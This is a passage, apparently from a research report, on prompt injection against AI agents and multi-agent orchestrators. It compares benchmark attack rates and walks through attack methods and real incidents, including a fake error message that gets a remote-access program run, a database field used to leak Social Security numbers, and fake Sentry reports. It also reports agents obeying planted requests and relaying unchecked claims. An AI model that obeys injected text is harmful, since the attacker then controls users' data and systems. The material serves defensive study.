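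The September card contains the cleanest comparison of attackers. Gray Swan had trained another version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports results for both the earlier version and this stronger one on the same models and the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios in brackets. Reasoning was on throughout.

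| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |

Against Opus 5, the stronger attacker's success rate was 34 times the earlier attacker's. Opus 5 had done much better than Fable 5 against the earlier attacker but did slightly worse against the new one. Probes cut the number of successful attempts against Opus 5 by four fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The probes therefore help a great deal when an orchestrator meets one such attack, but hardly at all when an attacker can try 200 times.

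Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 was actually answered by Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests. This implies Opus 4.8 followed the attacker in almost nine out of ten of its answers. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and the attacker succeeded in none of them.

Anthropic treats these rates as a stress test and does not expect them in real use. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it was then scored on. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and each failed attempt increases the risk that someone notices. But anyone can subscribe to a popular agent and practise attacking it without the eventual victim seeing, though they can't practise with the victim's own mail, files and current request. Anthropic will nevertheless use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on, which will make its coding scores look worse than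 past ones.

OpenAI has its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. Its indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Sol is close to the 3.1% of single attempts that succeeded against it on Gray Swan's benchmark. The 18-fold drop is good evidence that Astra is harder for GPT-Red to hijack than Sol is. It can't show whether Astra is harder to hijack than Opus 5, because a low rate may come from a resistant model or a weak attacker, and no test has run GPT-Red and Shade against the same models on the same tasks.

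### People attacking the new model directly

An attacker trained on older models may miss weaknesses that only a newer model has. The professional red-teamers' browser attacks have this limitation, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that they might not capture the vulnerabilities of Opus 4.8. The attacks may also make Opus 4.7 look worse than it is, because the red-teamers designed them to beat it.

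A live bug bounty avoids the problem by paying people to attack the new model itself. Anthropic and Gray Swan held their first for Opus 4.8. It lasted a week and had 12 scenarios, four each for coding, browsing and other tools. The organisers hid the models' names, and each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could inflate the count by repeating one attack. Anthropic calculated success rates over all attempts submitted in the chat. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 4.6 and comparable models from other companies, but worse than Opus 4.7.

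That last result agrees with the automated coding and desktop tests but contradicts the browser test, in which Opus 4.7 had the higher rate. The bounty is probably the better overall comparison of the two models, because its participants could adapt to both. It is less useful for comparing companies because, as on Gray Swan's benchmark, only the other companies' models may have had safeguards on.

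Few such results exist for the newest models. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card in July, and the September card for Fable 5.1 includes no live bounty results. The Fable 5.1 card's browser results again come from attacks first made against Opus 4.7, this time in 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, 2.09% against Opus 5 and 0.28% against Sonnet 5. With auto mode, no attempts succeeded against any of the three.

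### What a zero means

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios as a sign that the problem may be solved, but 129 scenarios are too few to support that. If each scenario independently has the same probability *p* of a successful attack, the chance of seeing none in *n* scenarios is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, a result of zero would occur less than 5% of the time.

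For 129 scenarios the bound is 2.3%. In other words, the test can't rule out that attackers would succeed in about one of every 43 scenarios like these, given ten attempts at each. The bound is no estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. Smaller tests leave much more room. A zero in 40 coding scenarios allows a rate of up to about 7%, and a zero in 14 desktop scenarios up to about 19%. (For so few scenarios, 3/*n* is slightly too high, and the exact equation gives the 19%.)

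The bound is based on the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts (ten per scenario) because the formula requires independent trials, and attempts at the same scenario are not independent, either here or on Gray Swan's benchmarks. Counting attempts would shrink the bound to 0.23%. Without safeguards, no attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded in 48 of the scenarios, while about half of all attempts succeeded in the 81 where at least one did.

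Even the larger bound accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that future scenarios resemble the tested ones, which Anthropic selected by hand, and that the attacker stays the same. The second assumption failed for Opus 4.5. With extended reasoning, the model had a rate of zero in the 14 desktop scenarios, so its upper bound against that attacker was 19%. Gray Swan then strengthened the attacker, which succeeded in 11 of the 14.

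A small change to the system can also raise a score above zero. No attack got through auto mode against Mythos 5 in July. In September, one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Fable 5, the publicly available version of the same model, after the hacking classifier had passed the task to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the case by hand and rated the scenario low severity. Outside researchers have also successfully attacked configurations that had scored near zero. Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) points to a report on Anthropic's coding agent, a different product from the one in the browser test.

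## What changes when the target is an orchestrator?

Most published attack rates come from tests in which a single agent reads the hostile text itself. An orchestrator often reads a subagent's report instead. The report may leave out the attacker's instruction, which protects the orchestrator. But it can also make the instruction seem more trustworthy, because text from an unknown web page now appears in a report from a trusted part of the system. In the most direct comparison so far, the effect of adding an orchestrator ranged from a modest fall to a fivefold rise in the success rate of nearly identical attacks, depending on the model.

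### A subagent that repeats what it read

The fake error message that Triedman and colleagues planted in a file could work through a well-behaved subagent that accurately reported what it had read. The researchers tried the attack on three open-source multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). They used two wordings of the user's request and three of the error message, and ran each combination ten times. They counted an attack as successful if the system ran the attacker's program, which would have opened a remote connection to the user's computer.

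When the user asked about a web page that led the system to download the hostile file, between 2% and 100% of attacks worked, depending on the framework and model. When the file was already on the computer, the range was 0% to 97%. Newer models resist planted text much better, so these figures are a poor guide to how vulnerable today's orchestrators are.

The study's comparisons between attacks are less dated. Standard injection templates worked 0% or 1% of the time on the same systems, and GPT-4o never opened the connection when the user asked it to directly. Yet in systems running on GPT-4o, the web version of the error-message attack worked between 58% and 90% of the time. A test that uses only obvious injections or openly harmful requests can therefore miss an attack that looks like a routine obstacle in the user's task.

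One agent's refusal did not protect the others. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version and warned in a comment not to execute it, but another agent did.

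An orchestrator that gives such an order is compromised, since it is carrying out the attacker's command. But the web attack also worked 60% to 100% of the time when AutoGen ran its agents in a fixed order, with no orchestrator choosing between them. Each agent could see part of what the others had done, and that was enough to spread the attacker's text.

Attacks sometimes succeeded more often when the orchestrator was more capable. On Crew AI, Triedman and colleagues also tried to steal personal data, which required building a profile of the user, downloading a script and sending the profile off. In all four comparisons that kept the subagents' model the same, the theft succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with the weaker GPT-4o-mini (65% against 42% in one comparison). The researchers suggest that better orchestrators complete multi-step attacks more reliably, as they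 do other multi-step work.

### One injection, several agents

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) attacks a system closer to the office assistant. The orchestrator directs a database agent, which answers questions from company records, and a notification agent, which sends email. The records include a private table of employees' Social Security numbers that only privileged users can reach. An attacker without that access writes an instruction into a public field, the name of a department. When a privileged user later asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in, the database agent reads the field, fetches the numbers and tells the orchestrator to send them to an outside address. The orchestrator then gives that order to the notification agent.

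The researchers wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one of which used knowledge of the database's layout. They tested each version with five user questions and three sizes of database, repeating every combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the exact numbers reached the exact address. Attacks succeeded about once in every four to nine runs against GPT-4.1-mini, once in nine to 20 against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and once in 17 to 56 against GPT-4.1. They succeeded once in 3,000 runs against o4-mini and never against Claude Sonnet 4. Knowing the layout helped the attacker only a little.

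Every success in this test involved a compromised orchestrator, because the notification agent sends mail only when the orchestrator tells it to. To find out what the orchestrator contributed, the researchers also ran the database agent alone. Because that agent could not send email, they changed the attacker's goal to copying the private data into the public table, and kept the wording of the attacks otherwise consistent. The table shows the average number of questions needed for one successful attack against the small, medium and large databases. Lower numbers mean a more vulnerable system.

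| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12, 25, 42 | 8, 10, 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167, 250, 167 | 42, 46, 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23, 30, 39 | 24, 41, 62 |
| o4-mini | 250, 250, no success | 225, 500, 450 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no success in any | 78, 450, 500 |

The orchestrator made GPT-4.1 roughly three to five times as vulnerable and GPT-4.1-mini up to three times, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly safer. The figures in the hundreds each come from a handful of successes, so the rows for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 show little more than that attacks sometimes worked. Naik and colleagues do not explain the increase. One possible reason is that their orchestrator had instructions to follow up on unclear answers, which could give an injection a second chance. The figures also count compromised systems rather than compromised orchestrators, because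 the database agent could copy the data on its own.

Another of their experiments combined the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the most vulnerable, GPT-4.1-mini. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the email attack had succeeded once in every four to nine questions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles, it still succeeded once in every six to 16. Claude Sonnet 4 had often recognised the original attacks as suspicious, but here GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the attacker's instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so Claude Sonnet 4 saw no direct sign of an attack.

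The reverse arrangement was much safer. With GPT-4.1-mini as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as its subagent, no attack worked in four of the six settings, and in the other two the attack succeeded once in 84 questions and once in 250. The resistant subagent protected a vulnerable orchestrator. The test covered only one pair of models, but within that pair, the attack's success depended far more on which model read the hostile text than on which model was the orchestrator.

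### Which agent the attacker reaches

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, compared attacks on the two halves of a simple system: a planner, which corresponds to the orchestrator, and an executor, which carries out the plan. They took 84 user tasks from AgentDojo and combined each with ten harmful actions and ten thefts of private information. For every point of entry, they ran all the combinations three times and used a program to check whether the harm had occurred. One system paired GPT-5-mini as planner with GPT-5-nano as executor, and the other used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. These are the results for harmful actions:

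| Where the attacker's text entered | GPT-5 models | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's first input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| The planner's instructions to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| The executor's report to the planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |

Corrupting the planner did the most damage in both systems. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the planner's role: a corrupted planner distorts how the whole task is divided, while a corrupted executor usually spoils only its own part. When they rewrote the agents' standing instructions instead, the planner was still the better target in the GPT-5 system (84.4% against 70.9%), but attacking either agent gave the same result in the Gemini 2.5 Flash system.

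The attacker in this benchmark can already write into the system's internal messages or its standing instructions, which is most of what a real attacker has to achieve, so none of these percentages is the chance that an outsider compromises an orchestrator. The last row of the table is still useful evidence about laundering, because these systems followed the instructions in hostile text about three times in four once it had entered a subagent's report.

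Paul and Nandy gave their attacker less access, limited to content that some agent would process, such as a user's input, a document or a database record. Their system processed financial documents using an orchestrator and five specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. For each of their 14 attack types, they wrote 50 payloads and rewrote those that failed in early rounds. They counted an attack as successful whenever the target agent acted outside its permitted role. They ran everything on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three success rates for each attack type.

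Attacks through tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time, attacks through messages between agents 31%, attacks on the orchestrator's coordination 28%, and direct attacks by the user 19%. The models are old and the figures use the worst result for each attack, both of which raise the rates, so the order of the attack routes is more useful than the rates themselves.

Paul and Nandy's eight attack types aimed only at the orchestrator succeeded 16% to 32% of the time, with an average of 24%. The three aimed at a specialist through a document, an outside service or a changed data format succeeded 38% to 48% of the time. Paul and Nandy still call the orchestrator the most vulnerable agent, because more than half of the attack types they designed target it, regardless of how often those attacks worked. In this system, the agents that read outside content were easier to compromise, though Dong and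 colleagues' results suggest that attackers would gain more from compromising the orchestrator.

An attack that passes from a specialist to a second agent has to succeed twice. Paul and Nandy describe several of their message attacks as starting from an agent that is already compromised. If the 31% applies only when the first agent is already compromised, and the two steps are independent, a hostile document would compromise both agents in about 13% of cases (43% of 31%). This calculation does not cover a subagent that merely repeats what it read, as in the attack by Triedman and colleagues, because that subagent does not need to be compromised.

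### Secure agents in an insecure system

One possible defence is to make every agent immune to instructions in the text it reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested this idea with CaMeL, one of the strictest defences available. CaMeL splits an agent into two models. The first sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that fixes in advance which tools the agent will use. The second handles emails, web pages and other untrusted content but has no tools. Hostile text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new action.

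The researchers built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2 and protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to also email the applicants' data to an outside address. The orchestrator's program had three steps: get the data, summarise it, and tell the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The injection changed neither this program nor the database agent's.

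The attack succeeded when the orchestrator included the summary, which still contained the attacker's instruction, in its message to the notification agent. CaMeL treats requests from an agent's user as trusted, and the notification agent's user is the orchestrator. CaMeL's planning model therefore treated the attacker's instruction as part of a legitimate request and added a step that emailed the data out.

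Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this can happen in any system of this kind with at least two agents and one source of untrusted content. They assume only that agents are flexible enough to read something and then use the result in a further request. If the agent that reads the untrusted source has a subagent, a user can ask it to read the source and instruct the subagent based on what it says. If the agent has an orchestrator above it, a user can ask the orchestrator to get the agent's findings and then send the agent a second instruction based on them. Either way, untrusted text becomes part of an instruction, and the receiving agent's plan depends on it. The proof shows that every such system has at least one request that exposes it, but not how often users make such requests or how often attackers exploit them.

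One experiment gives some idea of how often attacks on orchestrators succeed. Researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four subagents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. They counted an attack as successful if the system carried out the injected goal.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
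| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Without CaMeL, the rates cover about the same range as the 0% to 43.4% that Reflection AI found for single agents on AgentDojo, though the models differ. As with single agents, a low rate may not mean that a model resists attacks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 user tasks even with no attack present, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of them. GPT-5.5 scored zero here, but on Gray Swan's benchmark an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against it about a fifth of the time.

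Applying CaMeL to each agent stopped nearly every attack. It also blocked the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials, because that attack needs the database agent to make an extra query. In each of the about nine attacks that still succeeded, the attack passed from one agent to another inside an instruction. Securing the agents separately therefore left a small gap in this test. The gap could be larger against an attacker who targeted the handovers between agents, since the attack goals came from a benchmark for single agents.

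The researchers closed the gap by splitting messages between agents into two channels, one for instructions and one for data that never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. After that, no attack succeeded against any of the five models. The extra channel added little overhead, but CaMeL itself lowered the success rate for ordinary work by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of industrial tasks.

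In the case of the job applicants, the orchestrator was not compromised. It did exactly what the user asked, and only the notification agent acted for the attacker. The notification agent could not have detected the attack, because the attacker's instruction arrived in a genuine message from its own orchestrator. For a subagent, the rate that matters is how often its orders come from an attacker. That rate includes cases like this one, so it is higher than the rate of compromised orchestrators.

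### When the subagent is a weaker reader

Companies often give subagents cheaper models than the orchestrator's. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested the effect of this in two widely used coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, where Claude Opus 5 directed Claude Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex, where GPT-5.6 Sol directed GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents had to use a store of files to answer 180 two-choice questions about fictional events. The store held a genuine record and one or more forgeries supporting the wrong answer. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the reference line that every genuine record had.

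The researchers counted a failure when an agent answered correctly without the forgery but gave the attacker's answer with it. The table shows failures out of 180. A dash means they did not run the test.

| System and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker subagent | Orchestrator with equal subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
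| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

Delegation alone did no harm, since an equally strong subagent left the failure rate near zero. Delegating to a weaker subagent usually raised the rate sharply when the orchestrator would have noticed the forgery itself. However, several documents that merely repeated the false claim never misled Codex, even with a weaker subagent. Wang and Mannby stress in their summary that strong orchestrators almost never failed when they read the files directly, but that is true only of some forgeries. Codex believed the correction notice nearly every time, with or without a subagent. When the researchers removed the notice's two flaws, both systems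 failed in at least 173 of 180 cases, no matter which agent read it.

Part of the effect comes from what the subagent, Claude Haiku 4.5, left out of its reports. When Claude Opus 5 opened the five forged documents itself, it remarked on the missing reference line in all 180 runs. When Haiku reported on them, it mentioned the problem in only 96. Opus gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs where Haiku left the problem out (64%), and still did so in 21 of the 96 where Haiku mentioned it (22%). Anthropic acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model could relay subagents' claims without checking them, and that the card's coverage of multi-agent settings was limited.

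The experiment made checking harder than it usually is. In Claude Code, the researchers removed the orchestrator's file tools to force it to delegate, so it could not open the disputed record. In a smaller trial, an orchestrator told to read the record itself failed in none of 40 cases. Telling the system that the store might be unreliable cut failures from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40. The attack did not work in a code repository, where an agent can verify a claim with a single search.

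These failures are deception rather than compromise, because the forged files contained no instruction. When Wang and Mannby planted an explicit instruction addressed to automated readers, the agents resisted it in every system they tried it on. The failure rates of 11% to 71% with a weaker subagent in Claude Code therefore do not belong in an estimate of how often attackers take control. They do show that an orchestrator may have little information about where a claim came from. An attacker can use the same gap to make the orchestrator act, as happened with the paraphrased instruction in the OMNI-LEAK experiment.

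### Orders from unfamiliar agents

An agent may also encounter instructions from agents outside its own system. In an OpenAI test, an agent working on a browsing task without internet access could find a simulated message board in the browser's stored files. Posts on the board contained requests to disclose private information, promise favours or approve improper access. Among the samples in which the agent found the board, OpenAI counted how often it tried to communicate through the board and how often it complied with the requests.

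| Model | Engaged with the board | Followed the planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behaviour and revised it repeatedly, so 52% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would obey strangers in ordinary use. It is still far higher than the same model's 3.1% for a single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark. A model that usually ignores commands in web pages may be much more likely to follow what looks like a message from another agent. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to the GPT-6 models suggests that training can remove much of this tendency.

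An agent that followed the board was compromised, but it was not an orchestrator, and the apparent agents on the board were not its subagents. OpenAI notes that none of its measurements cover communication between agents working for the same user in the same Codex session, which is how an orchestrator and its subagents communicate. It had noticed such communication in internal testing.

OpenAI has tested one current product that does delegate. Its "dots" are agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra, handle email and other recurring work, and often pass jobs to subagents. In each of 100 simulated runs, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. GPT-Red had information about the dot's tools, its task and its rules on when to ask the user for confirmation. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red revised its emails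 after each failure, and all 2,638 attempts across 100 series failed.

The emails within a run are not independent, so the upper bound is based on the 100 runs, and it allows for a successful attack in up to about 3% of runs. Human testers reported problems with how dots handled sensitive information, after which OpenAI tightened the confirmation rules. According to OpenAI, the attacks it still knows of typically need a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques that combine several routes. The results are the best evidence that a current orchestrator can withstand large numbers of hostile emails. They are less informative about laundering, because OpenAI does not say whether the dots had subagents do any of the reading.

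### How far single-agent rates carry over

When an orchestrator reads untrusted content itself, it is in the same position as any other agent, and a single-agent rate for the same model, surface and safeguards is a reasonable starting point. When a subagent does the reading, two things have to happen before the orchestrator is compromised. The attacker's instruction must survive in the subagent's report, and the orchestrator must then obey it. The probability of both is the product

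P(instruction survives in the report) × P(orchestrator obeys the report).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office assistant's orchestrator follows 2% of injected instructions when it reads the emails itself and 10% when a subagent passes them on. If the subagent writes short summaries that keep the instruction 5% of the time, 0.5% of the injected emails compromise the orchestrator, a quarter of the rate without delegation. If the subagent copies the relevant passages in full and the instruction survives 90% of the time, the rate rises to 9%, more than four times the rate without delegation.

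Standard single-agent tests measure whether an agent obeys hostile text, which is neither of these probabilities. A subagent can pass the text on without obeying it, and may even be doing its job well by quoting it accurately. A subagent with a perfect score could therefore deliver every attack to its orchestrator intact. These tests also rarely present the hostile text as a report from the agent's own subagent, which is how an orchestrator would receive it.

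When an orchestrator's subagents do the reading, the single-agent compromise rate of the weakest model that reads untrusted content is a better guide than the rate of the model in charge. Two quite different experiments suggest this. One swapped the roles of GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other used forged records in Claude Code and Codex. The true rate could be several times higher or lower than this estimate. The only close comparison of the same attacks with and without an orchestrator used models from 2025, and its largest reliable change was about fivefold.

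That uncertainty is smaller than the differences among models and among attackers, which can change a single-agent rate by a factor of ten or more. Strictly separating instructions from data would reduce the uncertainty further, because hostile text could no longer reach a subagent as an instruction. Without this separation, a low rate for every agent in a system is good evidence that crude injections will fail, but weak evidence that the system will resist an attack written to pass through one agent and compromise the next.

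## What attacks on deployed agents have been recorded?

In two well-documented cases from 2026, an outsider hijacked AI agents in real use and harmed other people. One attack put unwanted software on developers' computers, and the other took tokens worth at least $150,000 from a crypto wallet. Neither these cases nor the demonstrations and planted attacks described below show an attacker taking over an orchestrator and using it to direct subagents. The wallet theft comes closest, because a payment bot followed an instruction in another AI system's public post.

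### Four grades of evidence

Reports of hijacked agents rest on very different kinds of evidence, which fall into four grades:

- Demonstrated flaw. Researchers show that an attack works, usually on their own accounts or on a copy of the system. They might email an injection to their own office assistant and watch it send their own contracts folder.
- Planted attack. Someone finds hostile text where real agents could read it, without knowing whether any agent obeyed.
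- Obeyed attack. There is evidence that an agent working for a real user or company followed the attacker's instructions.
- Harm. A victim lost money, data or control of a computer as a result.

| Case | Strongest evidence | Was the hijacked agent directing others? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Demonstrated flaw | Not shown |
| Claude for Chrome, July 2026 | Demonstrated flaw | Not shown |
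| Amazon AgentCore, October 2026 | Demonstrated flaw | No, the attacker reached the others with stolen credentials |
| Hostile text on websites, March 2026 | Planted attack | No hijacked agent identified |
| Agentjacking, June 2026 | Obeyed attack, with researchers as the attackers | Not shown |
| Cline, January and February 2026 | Harm | Not shown |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Harm | Partly, since Bankrbot obeyed Grok's public reply |

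### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

EchoLeak, which Aim Security published in June 2025, closely resembles an attack on the office assistant. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's email and documents. An attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, the instructions could make it leak internal information without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

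Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four more demonstrations, which separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. Their subjects ranged from a browser assistant to poisoned memory. In the browser case, the company Manifold Security found that any other extension installed in the browser could hijack Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Claude for Chrome waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but never checked that a person had made the click. A hostile extension could therefore fake a click and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently.

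The forged click shows that prompt injection tests don't cover every way to hijack an agent. Claude received a legitimate task in the usual form, so even a model that resisted every hostile web page would have carried it out.

Also in July, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a phishing link could let attackers take over an OpenAI tool for building agents and use it to create malicious ones. An attacker who controls how agents are built may not need to compromise an orchestrator later.

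The demonstration most relevant to multi-agent systems concerns AgentCore, Amazon's cloud platform for running agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Zenity built a simple agent and persuaded it, through chat, to reveal its temporary Amazon cloud credentials. Under AgentCore's default permissions, those credentials worked for every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could then download the other agents' source code, read their private conversations, retrieve stored keys and call internal agents that were never meant to be public.

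They also planted instructions in other agents' long-term memory to fetch orders from an attacker's web address before every answer. The stolen credentials would expire within hours, but the planted instructions would remain. This is the most severe form of compromise Brodt and colleagues describe, in which an attacker can keep sending new orders.

The researchers spread the attack by using the hijacked agent's credentials from their own computer, not by having it give orders to other agents. How far an attacker can get with one hijacked agent therefore depends on what its credentials allow, as well as on which agents it directs. The credentials also let an attacker call internal agents directly, so a subagent could receive hostile orders while its orchestrator was working normally. An estimate based only on compromised orchestrators would miss such attacks.

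Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability, calling it "expected and documented behavior". Zenity reported the exposed credentials in December 2025 and the broad permissions in January 2026. Amazon made the first step of the attack harder in February, and sometime between late June and late September it cut the default permissions so an agent could no longer call other agents or read their private conversations. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately found that a toolkit for setting up AgentCore also created overly broad permissions. Cornelißen points out that only the first step of Zenity's attack is new, since cloud security teams have dealt with excessive permissions for years.

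### Attacks found on real websites

Hostile text on live websites is better evidence of malicious attacks on agents than researchers' demonstrations, which are written to prove a point. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes injections that the company detected on malicious sites. Some were meant to make agents delete data, send money or leak sensitive information, and others to make them recommend a phishing site posing as a well-known betting platform. Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for constructing and hiding the instructions.

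Unit 42's main example is a scam page, first reported in December 2025, that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real-world prompt injection of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad-checking agent.

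Unit 42 also rates an injection's severity by the attacker's intent, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. A page with instructions to destroy data is rated critical even if every agent that reads it ignores them. The lowest ratings go to harmless jokes, such as asking for a flan recipe, and to text meant to stop AI systems from copying a site. According to Unit 42, earlier real-world cases were mostly small-scale manipulation, including CVs with hidden requests to hire the applicant and academic papers with hidden requests for a good review.

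Later reports suggest that attackers are increasingly interested in money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text intended to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. Such tools could make attacks more common, but their development does not show that any agent has followed injected instructions.

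### Agentjacking, and why press reports mix the grades

In June 2026, Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, took an attack it named "agentjacking" beyond a laboratory demonstration. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can report errors, and anyone can use that key to send a false report. Tenet's false reports contained a command presented as Sentry's advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent read the report and ran the command with the developer's privileges.

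Three widely circulated numbers from this research measure different things. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts 2,388 organisations as exposed, meaning that an attacker could send them false reports, though not necessarily that they all had coding agents reading those reports. Tenet also saw more than 100 agents act on injected errors, and it confirmed that agents had run its commands at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives a success rate of 85% in controlled tests of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

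Agentjacking is stronger evidence than EchoLeak because some of the agents belonged to real organisations. But the attackers were researchers, and no victim is known to have lost anything. Tenet says a hostile command could have taken cloud keys and private code.

CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* mentions that this was testing, but also describes the attack as "successfully compromising several Fortune 500 companies", which a reader could easily mistake for a series of break-ins. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, gives the 85% rate straight after mentioning over 100 "real-world targets", so the rate appears to describe those targets. Some of the confusion starts with Tenet's summary, which covers the exposed organisations, the controlled testing and the agents at real companies in a single sentence.

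Such mistakes are easy to make because people use "hijack" and "compromise" for both researchers' tests and real thefts, and "in the wild" can mean text found on a website or an attack that worked. Most of the findings come from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to emphasise the worst that could happen. News stories then shorten the findings, often cutting the conditions of a test first.

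The 85% is still far above the rates of 1% or less that the best models achieve on Gray Swan's benchmark. Tenet's attack had an advantage over many test injections because the planted command was presented as a fix for the problem the developer had asked the agent to solve. The fake error message used by Triedman and colleagues worked similarly. According to The Next Web, Tenet's attack succeeded even when the agents had been told to ignore untrusted data.

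Standard security software did not detect the attack either, because the developer's agent had permission to take every step. A company attacked this way by criminals might never find out. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific piece of text.

### A hijacked agent at Cline

The best-documented attack by an outsider began with an agent that sorted bug reports for Cline, which makes a coding tool that developers have installed more than five million times. In December 2025, Cline added the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, to its public code repository on GitHub. The agent read each new bug report and could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing a report.

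In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) explains how this put Cline's software releases at risk. An attacker could make the agent run a hostile program by putting an instruction in the title of a bug report. That program could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions by tampering with files that Cline's overnight release process would later reuse. Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, without success.

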